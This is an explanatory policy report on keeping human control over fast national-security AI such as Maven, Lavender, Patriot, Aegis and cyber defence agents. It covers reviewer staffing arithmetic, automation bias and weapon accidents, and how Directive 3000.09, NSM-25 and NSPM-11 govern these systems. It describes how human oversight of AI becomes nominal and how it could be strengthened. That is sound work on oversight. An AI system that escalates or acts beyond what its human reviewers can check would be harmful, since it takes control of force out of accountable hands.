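# Governing National Security AI That Acts Faster Than Its Operators Can Follow

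## What it means for a system to act faster than its operators can follow

Armed forces, intelligence services and cyber agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find things in sensor data, recommend responses and, in some cases, carry them out. Some of these systems work at machine speed, meaning that a person cannot examine each step before the next one begins. To govern such systems, a state has to keep people in control of what the systems do, and answerable for it, even though no one reviews each action beforehand.

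These agencies often share tools. Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform that gathers intelligence and helps plan strikes, has users in the US armed forces, US intelligence agencies and NATO allies, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, has a blueprint for AI agents that would protect critical infrastructure, CPO Magazine reported in July 2026. An agent here is a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal.

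Military planners call the steps from sensing to action the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes a sequence that runs from detecting a target to assessing the result of the attack. In between, a person or a machine has to fix the target's position, track it, choose a weapon and fire. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd proposed a more general model, the OODA loop, which divides any contest into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Cyber defenders go through much the same steps when they notice an intrusion, work out what it is, choose a response and block the intruder. Militaries want AI largely because it shortens this loop. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) counts a faster loop than the adversary's among the real advantages of autonomy.

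### Too little time, or too little foresight

People who worry about losing control of such systems often have two different problems in mind, speed and unpredictability.

Speed is the simpler of the two. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers about 20 kilometres in a minute, and an attacker may fire many at once. The crew of the ship under attack know what their interceptors do and could explain afterwards why the system fired at a particular radar track, but they cannot go through the reasoning for each track while the missiles are in the air. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides for this case by exempting certain defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from its most senior review.

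Unpredictability is a different problem from speed, because more time alone would not reveal the consequences. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) starts from the common view that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example of a failure in which an infrared sensor picks up the heat of several radiators close together and the software classifies them as people. If no such error came up in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting. Another ten minutes at the screen would not help them, since it would still show people. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to get evidence from elsewhere, and they would need some cause for suspicion to do that.

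Such errors have known sources even when nobody can foresee the particular error. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) published *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), which lists poor, missing or biased data as one cause of unpredictable outcomes. Holland Michel went further when UNIDIR released a later report of his, calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He says all complex weapons fail, so the distinctive part of his claim is that engineers cannot list an autonomous system's failures beforehand.

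The two problems can also arise together. *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, imagines two rival states that use software to estimate each other's intentions. One system puts the chance of aggression at 70 per cent and starts a defensive deployment. The other state's system classifies the deployment as a sign of imminent attack and responds, which appears to confirm the first estimate. Nobody has time to step in, and an engineer who had studied either system alone could not have foreseen the result, because it arises from their interaction. Marwala calls such escalations "flash wars". No such war is on record, though each step in the scenario is ordinary.

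The distinction affects the choice of remedy. More reviewers or a slower tempo can make up for a shortage of time, but a commander will still not know what an unfamiliar failure will look like.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control uses the image of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before each consequential action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person steps in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. The person in or on the loop is usually the operator, who runs or supervises the system in use, as distinct from the commander, who authorises its use.

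An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon has three categories for weapons with some autonomy. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law journal Just Security, matches the first two to the loop terms. The third match follows from the definitions.

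| Pentagon category | What the weapon can do | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select and engage targets, while an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without such supervision | Select and engage targets with no further input from an operator | Out of the loop |

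The fit is rough because a semi-autonomous weapon need not wait for approval before firing. An operator may have picked the target before launch, and the weapon may then find it without a radio link. An operator can also select a whole group at once, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, based on the original selection.

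The same hardware could also fall in different rows of the table, depending on the procedure its operators follow. Anduril, a US defence company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would put a human in the loop.

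The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require manual control of each engagement. Contrary to a common belief, US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* adds that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

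### Three kinds of system

Ship and missile defences are the oldest case. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that in the 1980s the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why people find older defences of this sort comparatively easy to control. The user knows roughly where force will occur and is on the spot to notice a change and switch the weapon off. The targets are also simple, since they are projectiles in the sky. The problem is therefore mostly one of speed. But these conditions reflect how militaries have used such weapons, and they can change. The Pentagon's exemption for defensive systems already covers networked weapons located away from the installation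 they protect.

AI targeting and planning tools belong to a second group, of which Maven is the best-documented example. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models look for possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video and mark each one with a yellow box. In a single program, a user can select a marked object, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Large language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and help them develop courses of action. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are broadly similar systems.

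Cyber defence agents are newer. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes systems that sense, reason and act in real time with little or no human intervention, and that are only beginning to appear in operations. An agent might block traffic, reroute it or feed an intruder false information. Each of these actions can be technically sensible and still disturb networks in another country, so an escalation that once needed a human decision can happen automatically. The US government nonetheless committed to using such agents for both "network defense and disruption" in its March 2026 cyber strategy, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Old equipment on the networks adds to the uncertainty. Responding to the British blueprint in CPO Magazine, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs cited an official audit that found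 nearly a third of government IT was legacy equipment.

The differences between these systems are a good reason to distrust general statements about "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another.

### How a decision-support tool can outrun the people who decide

Maven's users formally make every decision to strike. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, quoted by Task & Purpose, says the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. A decision-support system always counts as supporting it on paper, even if its users can't keep up with the system in practice.

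A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that an earlier study of Maven described an ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At either rate, one commander could not examine every case. These averages do not show how long anybody spent on a given target, because teams work in parallel and planners may have developed many of the targets long before.

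The tool also speeds up some steps much more than others. Software can find a building in an image and match a weapon to it in seconds, but working out who is inside may take as long as it ever did, and there are fewer people to do it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a US Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This compares exercises with a real war, so it probably overstates the reduction, but some of the other 1,980 people would have been checking one another's information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect users to check less because they assume the system has already done it, and commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs. They add that operators generally have no automatic warning when an AI output is likely to be wrong, and that a classifier can assign high confidence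 to a wrong answer. After approval, Maven can send target data and fire orders straight to artillery units, which removes a stage at which somebody might have noticed an error.

However, a tool that collects data could leave analysts far more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed, volume and staffing, and includes no error rates. Human judgement may well improve if commanders use the saved time for checking, but if they use it for more targets, each target gets less attention than before, even though a person still approves every one.

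### Where people can exercise control

People can control a fast system before it is fielded, before a mission, during the mission and after it. The Pentagon's directive provides for control at all four points for weapons. It excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover cyber agents or, on a plain reading, most planning software. An agency could still control those systems at the same four points.

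Before fielding a system, officials decide whether to build or buy it at all. They also test it and have lawyers review it. They can take months over a decision that the system will later make in milliseconds, so its speed doesn't hinder them. Their difficulty is predicting what the system will do, because they can only test for conditions that somebody thought of.

Before a mission, a commander decides whether to use the system in this place and against this enemy, and can set operating limits on what it may do, which targets it may act against, where and for how long it may operate, and how many actions it may take. The commander knows things the testers could not, such as whether civilians are nearby. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

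During the mission, an operator can approve, refuse or interrupt the system's actions, and an automatic stop can halt or slow the system when a measured threshold is crossed. Speed damages human control most at this stage. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports witnesses' testimony to Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. They testified after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had drawn attention to AI targeting. Some weapons allow no intervention during the mission. UNU gives the example of AI built into a cruise missile, whose errors nobody can correct once the missile is in flight.

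After the mission, investigators can use records to establish what happened, engineers can correct the system, and superiors or courts can hold people responsible. These steps cannot undo the harm, but they can prevent a repetition if taken soon enough. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, the Department of Defense normally requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in use. A system acting at machine speed may repeat the same fault many times before anyone has examined the first case, so commanders also need the authority to suspend it during the investigation.

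## Why human review fails as speed and volume rise

People who want human control over a fast system usually want somebody to approve each action before it happens. Whether anybody can do so is partly a question of staffing. If decisions arrive at a rate of λ per minute and a proper review takes t minutes, the agency needs at least

N = λ × t

reviewers at work at any moment. With fewer, unreviewed cases pile up until someone slows the operation down or shortens the reviews.

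### The arithmetic of review

The first day of the 2026 war with Iran, which had more than 1,000 targets, illustrates the formula. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave that count at a briefing two days later, according to the Department of War's official transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. A lone reviewer would have had only about 86 seconds per target. If each target needs 30 minutes of review and targets arrive at 0.69 a minute, N is 20.8, so at least 21 people would have to work for the full 24 hours without a break. Twelve-hour shifts would require 42 people, or 84 if two reviewers must look at every target.

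The same formula gives very different results at other rates. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day, a much slower pace than on the first day. Army Times reported a goal of a thousand decisions an hour for Maven.

| Pace | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | At 30 minutes each | At 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 2 | 8 | 29 |
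| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 4 | 21 | 84 |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour | 84 | 500 | 2,000 |

Twenty-one reviewers is not many for a campaign of this size, so volume alone did not make careful review impossible in Iran. But that number is a minimum, and it assumes that targets arrive evenly. If half of the thousand targets had arrived in the first four hours, the agency would have needed 63 reviewers during those hours. A team of 21 can review at most 1,008 targets a day, leaving almost no slack for a burst or a difficult case.

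The actual review times are not public. Caine described the attack as the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning, and said hundreds of the targets were pre-planned. An early review can go out of date, which press reports give as one cause of the strike on the school in Minab. Other testimony suggests that checks during the war were short. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, calls the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but gives no figure. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Central Command as saying that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He may have meant gathering data, checking it, or both.

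Adding reviewers helps when there are more targets to review, but it doesn't give any reviewer more time. If a missile will hit in ten seconds, each reviewer has at most ten seconds, however many reviewers there are. Cyber defence involves both too many actions and too little time. If an agent takes 100 actions a second, giving each action one minute of review would require 6,000 people, and every action would still be a minute late, which defeats the purpose of having the agent.

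ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The number comes from research on situational awareness, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People grasp very little in less than about three seconds, and gain little more after about seven. I doubt that a road scene is a good guide to a targeting screen, and it seems many operators would doubt it too.

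The five-second figure is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own view, based on past accidents, that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. In five seconds, an operator could notice that something is about to happen but could not check whether it should.

### The reported approvals in Gaza

The most specific claim about review times in a real war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers did little checking before approving the people it marked. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. According to Fortune (2024), the report also claimed that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, that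 its list reached as many as 37,000 people, and that intelligence officers knew it was only 90 per cent accurate.

One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. If the 90 per cent figure held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, and checking each target's sex would have cleared very few of the men among them.

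Fortune could not verify these accounts, whose sources are all unnamed, and the 20-second figure is one officer's description of his or her own habit. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists and described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess each strike individually. The reply mostly describes the rules, not how they are followed, and includes no review times or count of rejected targets. The officers' accounts and the IDF's description of its rules could both be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if the checks were as hurried as reported, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts.

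### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, affects trained people as well as novices. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, focusing mainly on healthcare, and estimated that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

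*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, then could change it after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the experimenters described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described also affected the results.

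If the same curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could do harm by moving operators from mild distrust to excessive trust. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone and measuring the change. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to the armed forces by comparing the US Military Academy with the general public. It rightly treats premature distrust, or algorithm aversion, as a danger alongside over-reliance, because an operator who ignores a correct warning can also get people killed.

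Medical research has measured more cleanly how bad advice affects experts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

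Reviewers also lose vigilance, and this problem gets worse as the system gets better. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of the hand, and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. If a targeting tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who spends 86 seconds on each case would see one error in about 24 hours of continuous work. After seeing the tool be right 999 times, the reviewer is unlikely to still be checking carefully when the error appears.

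Automation also erodes operators' skills. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that it takes away the practice operators need to take over when it fails. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes a similar point about military AI, that tools which reduce mental effort can also encourage people to hand over their judgement. Staff cuts probably make this worse. If 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, far fewer officers will ever have built a target file by hand, and in ten years the reviewers will come from that smaller group.

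### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence crews have worked with automation for decades, and their accidents show these failures in practice. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds to react.

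The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before anything fired. Within two weeks, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The tactical director supervising the engagement had ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare them, and had either forgotten or never known that this would fire a missile automatically. The new safeguard required a human action but didn't ensure that the person understood what the action did.

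Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which hit these allied aircraft. The crews were looking for very rare threats in a crowded sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board finding that in the first 30 days there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. Even software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

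John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the later effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance, wrote about the shootdowns in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017). He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". On this view, the Army had unintentionally removed humans from the loop by training them to trust the software.

The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job to Patriot with similar automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from the research centre CSET, attributes much of the difference between the two services to organisation. Patriot crews worked in a largely automatic mode that suited heavy missile attacks. On an Aegis ship, the captain chooses how much automation to allow and approves the rules under which the system may fire on its own, and the crew trains and certifies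 as a team. The paper concludes that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can encourage automation bias or help prevent it, though accidents remain possible.

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed sailors, but *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that flaws in software development and acquisition contribute to such accidents. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the sailors had to work it out from successive altitude readings during combat. Better training or a better display might have helped them cope.

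A more recent case makes it hard to treat Aegis crews as a safe model. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation. The system that identifies friendly aircraft and the data link between ships and jets had both been failing for weeks, but people on the cruiser believed both were working. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

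The *Gettysburg*'s crew had more time than the Patriot crews but did not use it. The cruiser had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time under way apart from the carrier, and one official complained that their joint training lasted only two days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little integrated training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong. Where the Navy had an advantage, it seems to have come from habits that a crew can lose within a single deployment.

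### When a nominal reviewer makes matters worse

The researcher Ben Green disputes that a weak check is better than none. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes up his argument that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Officials who would never approve an unreliable system by itself may approve it with a human reviewer, without asking whether the reviewer can catch its errors, so the review gives the system legitimacy but makes it little safer.

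The law can encourage nominal human review. Wilson and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection rules, some of which apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may escape those rules by adding a person to the process, whatever that person does. The Pentagon's directive creates a similar incentive because its senior review covers autonomous weapons but generally exempts semi-autonomous ones. A developer therefore has a reason to require an operator's approval even if the operator will have no time to think.

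A reviewer can also add mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two lowered performance when the AI was better alone and raised it when the people were. These results don't justify running an accurate targeting system unsupervised, because they measure average performance, and a reviewer in war may be there mainly to prevent a rare disaster, which would barely change an average. But an agency cannot assume that a person improves the result, and it should expect the benefit to shrink as the software improves.

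There is little field evidence on whether AI with human approval reduces harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when US forces introduced early military AI in Somalia. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the finding doesn't show that the software caused the rise, but it also doesn't support the claim that such tools protect civilians.

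### What makes a review worth having

Defenders of human review can accept most of this and still blame the failures on bad reviewing conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to do it. They hold that an overseer must be able to recognise when action is needed and to take it. In targeting and air defence, that requires time, independent information and the authority to refuse.

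Independent information is the condition agencies can most easily overlook. A reviewer who sees only the software's image is likely to repeat its mistake, as with the radiators mistaken for people. Another sensor, a recent report from the ground or a list of protected sites could reveal the error. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

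Reviewers need the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper. A lieutenant who may reject a target but must explain every rejection to a colonel, and never an approval, will learn to approve. An agency could track how often its reviewers say no. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. The agency can find out which by slipping in some cases with known errors, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch.

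Several changes to the design of a review have measured benefits, though mostly in civilian settings. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, such as by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. Participants liked them least, so operators may ask for designs that protect less against over-reliance. The review by Goddard and colleagues also lists training, making users accountable for their decisions, displaying advice less prominently, updating the system's stated confidence, and providing information instead of a recommendation.

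Explanations have helped less than their popularity suggests. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians the biased model's advice without explanations, their accuracy was 11.3 points below their unaided level. With explanations, it was 9.1 points below, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The better designs tend to take longer. Asking reviewers to reach their own view first increases t in the staffing formula, so the agency must hire more people or review fewer cases in full. If it spends two hours on each of the 100 most worrying of 1,000 daily targets and five minutes on each of the rest, it needs at least 12 reviewers around the clock, compared with 21 if every target gets half an hour. The saving depends on choosing the right 100. If the targeting software chooses them, it will miss the errors it makes with confidence, so some of the long reviews should go to targets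 chosen at random.

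## The rules national security agencies work under now

The main public US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It governs how the armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons with some autonomy. Most of its requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon. Designers have to leave room for human judgement, and senior officials have to approve the riskier weapons twice. The directive doesn't set how long an operator must spend on each target or how many operators must check it.

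### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the standard as requiring people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, a person could assess the surroundings, decide to launch, and leave the rest to the machine.

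The standard is workable at machine speed because the judgement can come before the launch. But a breach is hard to prove. Two officers could disagree about whether a ten-minute look at a map was enough judgement for a six-hour mission, and nothing in the directive would settle it.

Some of the other duties are more concrete. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the system will perform and which are left to the operator, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 apparently lacked this kind of knowledge.

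If the Army wants a drone that circles over an area and attacks any enemy air-defence radar it finds, officials first have to decide whether it is autonomous. It would count as semi-autonomous if an operator had selected a specific, discrete group of targets, such as a particular flotilla. Enemy air-defence radars, even those of a single model, are a class of targets rather than a discrete group, so the drone is autonomous.

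The next step is to check the exemptions from senior review. There are four:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a beam that stalls an engine

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at "materiel", so a base-defence gun that selects people as targets would still need senior review. The radar-hunting drone fits none of the four exemptions, so it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when a programme stops maturing its technology and starts engineering a product.

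| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
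| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

The early review mostly concerns plans, and the later one evidence. The drone needs both reviews again if a later change to its algorithms, intended targets or intended environment is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

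This process is weakest at the start, because the service that wants the weapon first decides whether it needs senior review, and submits it if so. A working group of officials from across the department can advise, but only when a service asks. Department guidance is supposed to make programmes document any decision that an exemption applies, so there is a record to check later. These decisions depend heavily on definitions, and Just Security's July article on them argues that people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

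In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. A waiver covers only those reviews, so the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment, and the directive's testing and legal duties still apply. Since the 2026 defence act, the department has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

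Outsiders have little idea how often any of this happens. When a reporter asked about specific weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Without a count of approvals, refusals and waivers, nobody outside government can tell whether senior reviewers stop bad weapons or approve nearly everything.

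### Fast systems outside the directive

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, or systems that are not weapons, so it excludes a large share of the fast systems now in use.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses its own radar targets | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode, with a supervisor | Yes | No |
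| Missile that homes in on a target an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Unarmed drone that finds targets for other weapons | No | No |
| Targeting and planning software such as Maven | No, on a plain reading | No |
| Cyber defence agent | No | No |

The line between weapons and other systems is odd for software. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to operators and rank the selected ones. Maven does much the same work. The directive requires realistic testing and understandable controls when the software is inside a weapon, but it probably doesn't cover software that runs on a workstation at headquarters and sends its results to the weapon, even though that software may affect a thousand strikes in a day.

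Systems outside the directive are still subject to other rules. The law of war applies to a strike however the planners found the target, and in 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for all its AI. One is that AI should be "governable", which includes being able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. But the main thing senior review adds is a requirement that a named official examine a specific system and sign for it, which a principle like this doesn't impose.

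Congress has started to fill the gap. Basumallik and colleagues describe a section of the 2026 defence act that orders a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven should easily qualify, but a cyber agent run by a team of 40 would not, even though the number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a system can do.

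The Pentagon could instead extend the two senior reviews to software that nominates targets or acts on other people's networks. Extending them to all AI would be impractical. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two reviews of each would mean 756 decisions for a few very busy people. A threshold based on what the software can trigger would keep the number manageable and treat a targeting tool the same way wherever it runs.

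### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, partly covered these systems for about 20 months. His administration issued an accompanying framework for AI in national security systems, including those of the intelligence agencies.

The framework banned some uses. Agencies could not take a human out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. They also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who were accountable for the estimate. The casualty rule applied to software whether or not it was part of a weapon, so it covered tools that Directive 3000.09 does not. For a wider group of "high-impact" uses, the framework required agencies to assess the risks, test in realistic conditions, train operators,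 keep monitoring the system and maintain an inventory.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

The new memorandum, NSPM-11, keeps general duties of care. Agencies must test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They may not use it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting these obligations. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the language on rights as lip service. That may be too harsh, since the memorandum still requires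 agencies to follow the law. But it has no equivalent of the casualty rule, and a general duty to be reliable is much harder to enforce than a ban on a specific practice.

It also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", without requiring that the correction come in time. A cyber agent that does its damage in two seconds would arguably meet this definition if engineers could fix it the next morning.

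Much of NSPM-11 orders agencies to write other documents. The armed forces and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. By then, their leaders also had to develop a joint training curriculum, a strategy for managing AI risks and standard testing methods. Agencies also have to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't shut the system down on its own authority, so the agency needs someone with the authority to do it.

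A replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were both due within 90 days. Either could restore some of the old framework's specific limits, but the public would not know if the annex did.

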